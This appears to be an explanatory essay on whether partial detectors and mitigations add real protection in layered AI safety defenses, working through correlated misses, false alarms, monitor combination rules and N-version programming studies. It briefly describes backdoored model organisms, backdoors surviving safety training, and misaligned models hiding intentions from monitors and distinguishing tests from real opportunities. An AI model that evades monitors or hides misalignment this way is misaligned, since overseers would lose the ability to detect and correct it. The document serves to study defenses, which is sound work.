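# What partial detectors and mitigations add to layered AI safety defenses

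## What is the argument for keeping techniques that catch only some failures?

Defense in depth means using several protections at once, so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. The usual example is a nuclear plant, where operators try to keep normal operation reliable but also maintain surveillance equipment and emergency plans in case something goes wrong. AI developers have adopted the idea because none of their safety techniques works every time.

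Researchers who propose a new technique often test it on a small set of failures and find that it catches or prevents some of them. A common argument for keeping such a technique is that it will be one layer among several, and the other layers will deal with what it misses. This may well be right in a given case, but it depends on several claims that a small test usually doesn't check.

### Detectors, mitigations and benchmarks

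A layer is one detector or mitigation in a defense that has several. A detector flags failures. It might be an AI model that checks another model's output for signs of sabotage, or a probe, which is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text. A mitigation, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, makes failures less frequent.

Suppose a monitor flags 120 of 200 known failures. Its catch rate is 60%, and its miss rate, the share of failures it lets through, is 40%. If it also flags 30 of 1,000 harmless outputs, its false alarm rate is 3%. A developer can usually lower the miss rate by setting the monitor to flag more outputs, but this raises the false alarm rate, so judging a monitor requires both numbers. Mitigations have miss rates too. If extra training cuts harmful answers from 50 to 20 in every 1,000 requests, 40% of the failures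 remain.

Researchers have to produce the 200 failures themselves, because serious failures are rare and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. A stress-test benchmark is a fixed set of failures produced deliberately to measure how well a technique works. Many benchmarks use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can try safety techniques on them. One popular kind has a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes model organisms as one product of stress tests, in which testers try to show that some assumption in a safety plan is false.

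A benchmark gap is a difference between the failures in a benchmark and the real failures they stand for. For example, a backdoored model may react to one fixed phrase, while a real model that misbehaved selectively might react to many subtle cues. An artifact is a feature that benchmark failures have because of how researchers made them, and that real failures may lack. If every model organism in a benchmark got its flaw from the same short round of training, that training may leave a trace inside the models, and a probe that picks up the trace will score well without detecting the flaw.

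Much of the discussion of layered defenses takes place in AI control, the study of measures meant to keep an AI system safe to use even if it is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. One such measure is limiting which files an AI agent can open.

### One sufficient technique or several partial ones

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has often looked for a single technique reliable enough to suffice alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls this the "unitary model" of AI safety. A persuasive version relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A sufficiently capable deceptive system could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking the internal processes behind its answers would be much harder, so overseers who could read those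 processes would know whether it was deceiving them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expressed a related hope in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that developers who could look inside models might "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

Dung and Mai think that expecting any one technique to prevent catastrophe by itself asks too much of it. A catastrophe is an extraordinary harm, so the tolerable chance of one is extremely small, but every technique depends at some point on people who write code and on hardware that can break. Several techniques together can in principle reach a target that none of them could reach alone. Dung and Mai compare one technique that has a 0.01 chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 0.1 chance. If the ten fail independently, and an accident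 requires all ten to fail, the chance of an accident is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique.

The example does not quite fit partial techniques, because Dung and Mai have in mind layers that should each be sufficient if they work, and a probe that misses 40% of a benchmark is not sufficient by itself. Even if a high safety target requires several layers, that does not show that any particular technique should be one of them.

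### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered defenses comes from accident research. In *Human error*, an article for medical readers, James Reason (2000) observed that high-technology systems have many defensive layers, including alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, and written procedures. In practice, each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

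*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to nuclear engineering. The psychologist James Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew the first version in 1987. Wreathall sketched overlapping planes, based on his industry's idea of defense in depth, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an air-safety investigator in Australia, later compared the picture to cheese.

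Dung and Mai's one-in-ten-billion figure depends on assuming that the holes in different slices are independent, but people disagree about what the Swiss cheese model assumes about the holes. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes holes that "open and close at random" and line up by chance. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objects that the model treats the barriers as independent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, similarly criticizes the model, placing it among older ones in which failure is "assumed to be random".

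Reason's text only partly supports that reading. He writes of holes that line up momentarily, but also that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurrent patterns. He attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people on the spot, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers and managers, and they can leave holes, such as alarms that nobody trusts, for years before anything happens. Either can weaken several slices together. At Chernobyl, in Reason's example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives a more ordinary example, in which hurry makes holes in two slices because a rushed technician hangs an x-ray film backwards and a rushed surgeon does not notice.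 According to the agency, the holes in health care line up more often than they would if they were independent.

The Swiss cheese model fits independent holes and holes with a shared cause equally well. In a remark that Larouzee and Le Coze reproduce, James Reason conceded that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and added that he had never intended it as a scientific model on that level. It explains well how an accident can get past many defenses, but estimating how often that will happen requires other evidence.

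Not everyone who knows the Swiss cheese model takes it as advice to add layers. Perneger asked 85 people who claimed to know the model well how to use it to make health care safer, allowing multiple answers. Of the respondents, 89.4% chose plugging a hole and only 31.8% chose adding a slice. They were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for their profession as a whole.

### Who makes the argument

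Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan two lines of defense against a misaligned system. Training methods should produce an aligned model, and measures such as monitoring and access control should limit the damage if training fails. They aim for defense in depth because "in practice there will remain some holes" in the training methods. Their plan against misuse by human users is also layered. They want different people to build the misuse safeguards and to attack them in tests, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

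OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement, lists "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy" as one of its principles. OpenAI thinks there is probably no single intervention that is the solution, and it describes layers that would all have to fail before an incident could occur. It adds that each safeguard has unique strengths and gaps. The statement contains no measurement of how much the gaps differ, but OpenAI does report testing its components end to end as well as individually, and an end-to-end test could expose gaps that the safeguards share.

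In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) applies the argument to his own field, interpretability. He contributed to the DeepMind paper, so his view is not entirely independent of it, though he wrote the post in a personal capacity. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now doubts that, without a breakthrough, either interpretability or methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs will offer high reliability against a superintelligent system. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three layers that each failed one time in ten would reach that figure if their failures were independent, and Nanda writes that interpretability can add "de-correlated signal". He argues that "flawed methods can still be useful", above all for powerful systems that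 fall short of superintelligence, but does not promise that a portfolio of them would reach 99.9%. He again called for a portfolio of different methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Anthropic has a related proposal, "bumpers", that relies on repeated opportunities to catch misalignment.

Statements from 2026 repeat the argument with more confidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of a new model for long-running tasks after several incidents. It then rebuilt the safety system around defense in depth and the monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats defense in depth as a core principle of risk management and describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors as increasingly common. It also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate.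 *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, makes the strongest claim: each layer handles its own kind of failure and also provides some "residual coverage" where the others have gaps. This is a sensible design goal, but the claim that existing layers work this way needs evidence.

OpenAI and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) also disagree about what counts as a layer. OpenAI counts several strands of safety training separately, including teaching a model values, teaching it to follow instructions and making it robust to hostile inputs. *From Alignment to Access Control* counts all such work on one model as a single layer with a smaller hole. An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Dung and Mai cite, supports the stricter count, because it found that a backdoor in a model could survive three standard kinds of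 safety training combined. The experiment tested only one kind of flaw, which the researchers had planted, but someone who counted the training as three layers would have badly overestimated the protection against it.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument for keeping a partial technique has four premises:

1. The technique catches or prevents a share of the failures in a benchmark.
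2. It would catch or prevent a similar share of real failures.
3. That share includes failures that all the other layers miss.
4. The cost of adding the technique is acceptable.

A published experiment normally supports the claim about the benchmark, but its sample size limits how precise that claim can be. If a detector catches 12 of 20 failures, its catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Even this least controversial step therefore raises the question of how to design a benchmark that can show a real improvement.

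It is harder to check whether benchmark results hold for real failures, since real failures are mostly unavailable. A commenter on Nanda's post noted that methods that simply ask a model whether it has hidden goals have looked powerful on model organisms. But the commenter argued that AI companies put much more care into making a model seem like a friendly chatbot than researchers put into a model organism, so a real model could be much better at giving reassuring answers. Nanda agreed in principle. To test the premise, researchers have to find out whether detectors and auditing tools respond to a flaw or to artifacts of how someone planted it, and whether differences between benchmarks and real failures cause several layers to miss the same failure.

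A technique's residual catch rate is the share it catches of the failures that all the other layers miss. This can't be worked out from its ordinary catch rate. Suppose a probe that flags 120 of 200 failures is added to the monitor, which also flags 120. The probe might flag the same 120, for a residual catch rate of zero, or it might flag all 80 that the monitor missed and 40 that it caught. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that set out to make the case for defense in depth in AI, defines it as layers such that "each layer reduces the chance of catastrophe". By that definition, a probe that flags only the same 120 failures is not a layer. Which case is typical depends partly on why layers built by different teams miss the same failures, whether different models and techniques fail in different places (Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared), and whether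 one layer changes the failures that reach the next. The answers also have to hold for real failures, so low overlap on a benchmark is not enough if the benchmark gap affects both layers.

Safety layers have drawbacks beyond the computing power they use. Every detector produces false alarms that someone has to review, and a mitigation can make a model less useful. Shah and colleagues note that removing a dangerous capability from a model may harm beneficial uses too much to be practical. Dung and Mai call such drawbacks a "safety tax" and point out that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to proceed without the protection. Whether the drawbacks of a layer are acceptable depends on how many additional failures it stops, so judging them requires some estimate of its residual catch rate.

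## How much does one more partial layer add, and what does it cost?

A second layer adds more protection when it misses fewer of the same failures as the first. It is worth adding only if that protection outweighs its downsides, many of which come from false alarms.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose a developer has a monitor that misses 40% of failures and is considering adding a probe that misses 50%. The joint miss rate is the share of failures that both layers miss. If each layer gets a score of 1 for every failure it misses and 0 for every failure it catches, the product of the two scores for a failure is 1 only when both layers miss it. The average of that product over all failures is therefore the joint miss rate.

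The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the averages are simply the miss rates, m₁ for the monitor and m₂ for the probe, so the joint miss rate is m₁m₂ plus the covariance. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with frequency m and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), which gives:

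joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For the monitor and the probe, m₁m₂ is 0.20 and the square root is about 0.245. The result depends heavily on r:

| How the misses are related | Joint miss rate | Share of the monitor's misses that the probe catches |
|---|---|---|
| The layers never miss the same failure | 0 | 100% |
| Independent (r = 0) | 0.20 | 50% |
| Moderately correlated (r = 0.3) | about 0.27 | about 32% |
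| The probe misses everything the monitor misses | 0.40 | 0% |

The joint miss rate can be zero here only because the two miss rates add up to less than 100%. If the monitor missed 70% of failures and the probe missed 60%, at least 30% of failures would get past both, however different the layers were.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived the same relation for methods of finding software faults. They illustrated it with an experiment on two simulated railway signaling programs, each containing eight planted faults. The final data covered 27 students who checked the code and 36 others who tested the programs. In one program, checkers missed 41% of the faults on average and testers missed 47%. If the misses were independent, a checker and a tester would both miss 19.4% of the faults, close to the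 19.9% estimated from the data. In the other program, independence predicted 21.7% but the estimate was only 17.9%, because faults that were hard for checkers tended to be easier for testers. One fault got past 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers.

These estimates come from 16 faults, and no checker and tester worked as a pair. The researchers combined the miss rates of separate groups, assuming that one person's success on a given fault did not affect the other's. Still, the data suggest that adding a second method can catch more faults than repeating the first, even without negative correlation. In the program where the correlation was slightly positive, two checkers would together miss 23.5% of the faults and two testers 28.2%, compared with 19.9% for one of each.

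### Why the residual catch rate matters more

The last column of the table is the probe's residual catch rate. The joint miss rate is the monitor's miss rate multiplied by one minus this number, so once the monitor is in place, the residual catch rate alone determines how many more failures the probe will stop.

A weaker detector can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the developer could add an audit instead of the probe. The probe catches 50% of failures, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the monitor's. The audit catches 35%, but its misses are independent of the monitor's. Out of 1,000 failures, the monitor misses 400. The probe would catch about 126 of those, and the audit would catch 140. Dung and Mai similarly think researchers should often prioritize techniques that fail in different conditions from existing ones, even over techniques that fail less often.

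A monitor can catch a far smaller share of the harmful requests that a model would answer than of harmful requests overall. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors that check requests before the model Gemma-4-31B-IT answers them. Because of its safety training, the model already refuses many harmful requests, so a monitor adds protection only on the ones it would answer. Karne took 647 harmful requests and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The text classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct versions, but only 35% of the 71 direct versions that the model answered at least once in eight attempts. All seven monitors caught a smaller share of the requests that the model answered than of those it refused.

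### Three or more layers

With more than two layers, the correlation between each pair is not enough to determine how many failures get past all of them. Suppose three detectors each miss half of all failures, and every pair has a correlation of zero. If the detectors are fully independent, 12.5% of failures get past all three. But the figure could also be 25% or zero. It is 25% if there are four equally common kinds of failure, one of which gets past all three detectors while each of the others gets past a different single detector. It is zero if all three detectors catch one kind and each of the others gets past a different pair. In both cases, each detector misses half of the failures and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as they would if the detectors were independent.

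Small departures from independence matter more as the number of layers grows. Dung and Mai's figure of a one-in-ten-billion chance that all ten layers fail assumes that each layer fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose instead that a single condition (a common cause) defeats all ten layers in one case in 1,000, and that the layers fail independently the rest of the time. The chance that all ten fail is then about one in 1,000, ten million times higher. The correlation between any two layers would still be less than 0.01, much too small to notice in a benchmark with a few hundred failures.

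Ten layers that together fail one time in 1,000 are still a hundred times better than a single layer that fails 10% of the time. But nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so an eleventh layer with the same weakness would add almost nothing.

### Repeated chances to catch a failure

So far, each layer has had one chance to catch each failure, but some failures recur. A model that tends to sabotage code might do it many times, and a developer who catches it once can withdraw the model and investigate. Even a weak detector may then be enough. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of catching each occurrence, the chance that it catches at least one of 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

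On average, nine occurrences would get through before the first catch, so the calculation is reassuring about failures that do limited harm each time, but not about a single act that does irreversible damage. The reassurance also depends on someone acting on the catch. If a reviewer dismisses the alarm, or the only response is to block that one output, the model can fail again.

Independence is a strong assumption here too. A detector might catch 20% of occurrences for half of the kinds of failure and none for the other half. Its average catch rate is still 10%. Over 30 occurrences, it would almost certainly catch a failure of a kind it can detect. For a kind drawn at random, the chance of a catch is therefore about 50%, even over 300 occurrences.

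A short test would hardly reveal the problem. With two occurrences, the chance that the detector misses both is 82%, compared with 81% if every kind of failure were equally easy to catch. Littlewood and colleagues proved more generally that repeating one technique leaves at least as many faults undetected as independence predicts, and that for two applications the excess equals the variance of the technique's miss rate across faults. In this example the variance is 0.01, which is the difference of one percentage point.

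### The bumpers proposal

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes a plan for aligning early human-level AI systems that relies on repeated chances to catch misalignment. Developers would train a model and audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would repeat this until no warning signs remained, or change plans if they kept failing in the same way. Monitoring after release would give them further chances to catch misalignment.

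Bowman does not think any of the methods is reliable enough alone. But he expects half a dozen of them, each developed to a high standard, to be sufficient for systems not much more capable than human experts. He expects this because the methods would be "largely-independent". A misaligned model would have to hide its intentions from tools that examine its internal workings and from people reading its written reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities to cause harm from the many artificial ones in its tests.

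This is a reasonable argument that the methods would fail for different reasons, but it includes no catch rates or correlations. If six methods each caught 40% of misaligned models independently, fewer than 5% would get past all six, but if one in ten had a trait that defeated every method, more than 10% would get through. Bowman observes that developers have found essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is only weak support, since developers would be least likely to know about misalignment that evaded every method.

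Bowman also says that each retraining after a warning sign slightly favors models that can evade the tests. He thinks an excellent set of bumpers might survive thousands of rounds of retraining, but with only two or three bumpers, even a handful of rounds could be too many. Repetition is risky even if the tests never get weaker. Suppose they catch 95% of misaligned models. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 95% of attempts do, nearly half of the models that pass are misaligned, because developers keep trying until something gets through. Bowman says the danger therefore depends partly on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

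To look for shared weaknesses, he proposes that a separate team, with full knowledge of the bumpers, try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them. If the team succeeds, the developers learn where the set is inadequate. If it fails, he regards the result as only indirect evidence of safety, because many possible misaligned models remain untested.

### How false alarms add up

Checking a model's outputs repeatedly gives a monitor more chances to catch a failure, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. For this reason, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence of outputs. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will raise at least one in about 26% of safe 30-step sequences.

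Adding detectors has a similar effect if the developer follows the most obvious rule and raises an alarm whenever any detector flags something. Suppose an AI system produces a million transcripts, and 100 contain failures. One detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 10,000 harmless transcripts. Three independent detectors with that rate flag about 29,700. Even if the three caught every failure, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take about 2,500 hours.

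Computer security researchers have dealt with false alarms for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, more than the catch rate, limits how well an intrusion detection system can perform. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector without considering how rare intrusions are. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the alarms would make the detector useless, and proposes policies that use waiting times instead of acting on every alarm.

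Detectors have a lower combined false alarm rate when their false alarms coincide. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that the combined rate always lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. For three detectors at 1%, it is between 1% and 3%. Without evidence that the false alarms overlap, a developer who wants to guarantee a combined rate of at most 1% has to limit each detector to about 0.33%, which makes each of them miss more failures.

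The same paper reports tests of up to three classifiers for detecting changes in the data that a safety system receives. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third detected no more. The researchers did not tighten the thresholds as they added classifiers, so the two extra detections could partly result from more alarms overall.

Developers may also underestimate the individual false alarm rates that they combine. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a simulation with 12 independent detectors, whose thresholds the researchers chose so that none gave a false alarm on two short sets of harmless data. On new harmless data, individual false alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and the combined rate was 98.5%. Two sets are a very small sample, but larger samples don't remove the problem entirely. Karne used 10,000 harmless prompts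 to set thresholds that flagged 1% of them, but the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from another source.

### Other ways to combine detectors

Instead of the any-flag rule, a defense can use an all-flag rule, which raises an alarm only if every detector flags the transcript. A staged rule runs one detector on everything and a second detector only on what the first one flags. An averaged-score rule raises an alarm if the average of the detectors' suspicion scores is high enough. The following figures are for two independent monitors, each with a 60% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate, on the same million transcripts with 100 failures.

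| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 60 | about 10,000 |
| Any-flag | 84 | about 19,900 |
| All-flag | 36 | about 100 |
| Staged | 36 | about 100 |
| Averaged score | depends on the scores and the threshold | depends on the scores and the threshold |

Under the any-flag rule, the second monitor catches 24 more failures and raises about 9,900 more false alarms, or about 410 for each additional catch. The original monitor raises about 170 false alarms per catch. If the monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.3, the second monitor would catch about 17 more failures, with nearly 590 false alarms for each.

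The staged rule makes the same decisions as the all-flag rule, but the second monitor reads only about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million, so it can be slow or expensive. Geer (2005), in *Read two biometrics, get worse results*, describes the usual medical version, in which doctors first give everyone a cheap test that misses very few cases, then give a more accurate, possibly more expensive test to those who test positive. The drawback is that later stages cannot catch a failure that the first stage misses.

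Which rule works better depends on which mistakes the detectors make. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, any-flag rules are useful when detectors miss different failures, and all-flag rules are useful when they raise different false alarms. The paper's experiment combined a monitor that used a model's internal features with a simple hand-written sentence parser. The all-flag rule caught every target case with no false alarms. But the parser would have done equally well alone, because it raised no false alarms and must have flagged every target case for the all-flag rule to catch them all.

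Geer was responding to Daugman's warning, in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, that two tests can be worse than one. Daugman considers two independent identity tests, such as a voice test that wrongly accepts 1% of impostors and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users, and a fingerprint test for which both rates are 0.1%. In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the fingerprint test alone makes 200 errors. Requiring people to pass both tests raises the total to 1,100, because the system accepts only one impostor but rejects 1,099 genuine users.

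Counting every error equally is reasonable for a door lock but less so for an AI system, where one missed failure might be far worse than 1,000 false alarms. Daugman also notes that requiring both tests can reduce total errors if the weaker test's threshold is set so that it rejects genuine users at less than twice the stronger test's error rate. The thresholds therefore have to change when a layer is added, and not only because of the alarm budget.

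### Comparing layers at equal alarm budgets

A developer who can accept 9,900 more false alarms can use either a second monitor or a lower threshold on the existing one to catch more harmful cases. A fair test of a new layer therefore compares defenses that flag the same share of harmless cases.

Karne compared a single monitor with a pair on 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding a second classifier, WildGuard, and flagging any prompt that either one flagged reduced the misses to 108 but raised the false alarm rate to 1.8%. With its threshold loosened to give the same 1.8% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. Loosening the threshold therefore accounted for 37 of the 45 fewer misses, without a second classifier.

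When Karne held the total to 1%, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor under the any-flag rule. The best pair missed 163 requests (95% confidence interval 145 to 180), so it was not clearly worse either. All seven monitors together missed 184, because each had to use a much stricter threshold. Averaging scores helped one pair, gpt-oss-safeguard with WildGuard, which then missed 133. One success among 21 pairs could be partly luck, but it suggests that a monitor can add useful information even if letting it raise alarms by itself is a poor way to use it.

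In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne attributes much of this to the monitors' shared reliance on explicit wording. The experiment deliberately used requests that differ in how explicitly they are worded, so it does not show that stacking monitors would do as badly on other failures.

### Arguments against adding layers

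The dispute about whether extra layers justify their cost is older than current AI. In safety-critical software, separate teams sometimes write several versions of the same program in the hope that the versions will not fail together. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, report that opponents consider the benefits limited and think better engineering of a single version could achieve similar results with less cost and complexity. Supporters reply that this is unproven and that diversity is obviously advantageous and feasible. Popov and Strigini think the two sides cannot settle the matter rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit in a given situation.

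OscarD's Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) raises similar concerns about AI safety. Layers take money and skilled people that could instead make one layer much better, and a single researcher may accomplish more by concentrating on one layer. A defense with many parts is also harder to understand. The parts can interfere with each other, and some auditing tools have made the auditors who used them less successful. For a system much more intelligent than people, OscarD would rather have one strong safety argument in which every step is easy to check than many weaker arguments, but admits that strong arguments are hard to find.

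The post's most serious objection is that intelligent attackers, unlike natural accidents, search for the holes in a defense, and a capable enough attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. OscarD's example is a government's hackers, whom no collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop. This is a good reason not to rely on miss rates from a benchmark in which nobody was trying to evade the layers. But OscarD accepts that partial layers with little correlation could still be very useful against attackers, even if each had only a small chance of stopping an attack, and that layers can cause delays or reveal an attack under way.

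A commenter on the post objected to treating the question as a choice between many weak layers and one strong one. The commenter wrote that in safety engineering, the Swiss cheese model is a reason to add a second barrier even if the first seems excellent, not an excuse to build weaker ones. OscarD replied that developers have to choose anyway because resources are limited. Both points seem right, but they apply to different decisions. If a technique already exists and takes few resources to run, the alternative is often just to leave it out. If it still needs years of development, the alternative could be improving something else.

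Extra protection can also create false assurance. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* identified three ways that adding guards at nuclear facilities might make them less secure: one error can affect several protections, guards may do less because they expect others to do the work, and an organization that feels safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested these ideas in *How a System Backfires* by simulating a simple security system. In the simulation, shared errors could make the system less secure as it gained guards, and reduced effort made that effect worse. Greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire.

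Specialists disagreed about how far Sagan's argument extends. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another's performance, and thought the same issues arise wherever people decide how many staff to assign to a critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended an approach based on risk assessment. A software detector works the same whether or not another is running, but the people who review the alarms might put in less effort when there are more detectors, and a developer might release a model sooner because it has passed more tests. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation gives some reason to doubt that added risk-taking would cancel the benefit of a layer, but it modeled a generic security system, so it is weak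 evidence about how AI companies behave.

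## Why do separately built layers miss the same cases?

Teams that build monitors independently might expect them to miss different failures. Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority output, so a mistake in one version should do no harm. The idea dates from 1978, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Cost was a major obstacle, but language models have now made writing a program several times cheap enough that people are experimenting with the idea again.

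By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways had a signaling system that turned the lights red if its two programs disagreed. Predictions of how reliable such systems would be usually assumed that their programs failed independently.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million new inputs. For each input, they compared each version's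 241 results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
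| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused more than one of them to fail. The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

Judging by the same data, a second version would still have been very useful. When one version failed, any given other version failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time on average, so it would have been right in about 98% of those cases. If the versions had failed independently, the second would have failed in about 0.05% of those cases. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated how often two versions fail together by a factor of about 36.

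Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. That mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

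About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all affected versions from both universities. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may lead different people to the same error. Compilers and tests may also contribute by catching unusual mistakes and leaving the common ones behind. AI monitors could likewise end up with the same blind spots if different teams refine them on similar benchmarks.

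### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected the experiment as a test of their method. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. He and his colleagues also pointed to their own six-version experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

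Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. The group had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, some of the faults behind shared failures were in unrelated parts of the programs. Similarly, two detectors could miss the same failures even if they work differently.

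Knight and Leveson also argued that their versions could differ more than UCLA's, because their specification described only what the program should do, while UCLA's 64-page specification included detailed algorithms. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than those in the only earlier UCLA experiment with a published failure rate, though the inputs in that experiment may have been unusually difficult.

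Knight and Leveson's best evidence is a later experiment led by NASA. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied 20 programs developed at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the development process closely resembled the one their critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. The researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

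All these experiments used student programmers and small programs. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that calculations that assume versions fail independently could make N-version programming look more reliable than it is, not that the method was useless.

### Some cases are harder for everyone

Shared mistakes only partly explain why separately built layers miss the same cases. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that when some inputs are harder than others, versions of a program written by completely independent teams will fail together more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent.

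Their argument applies equally well to AI safety layers. Let q(x) be the share that would miss a particular failure x, out of all the monitors different teams might build for the same task. If two of these monitors are chosen at random, the first one missing x doesn't change the probability that the second does, because q(x) already accounts for how hard x is to catch. The chance that both miss it is therefore q(x)².

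The joint miss rate is the average of q(x)² over all failures. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

joint miss rate = (mean of q)² + variance of q

As with repeated use of a single detector, separately built layers miss the same cases more often than independence predicts, and the excess equals the variance in how hard failures are to catch. This variance is zero only if every failure is equally hard to catch, whatever the average difficulty.

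Suppose 90% of failures are easy, and each monitor misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each monitor misses 95% of those. Each monitor then misses 14% of all failures.

| Number of monitors | Share of failures that all of them miss | Share if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 0.3% |
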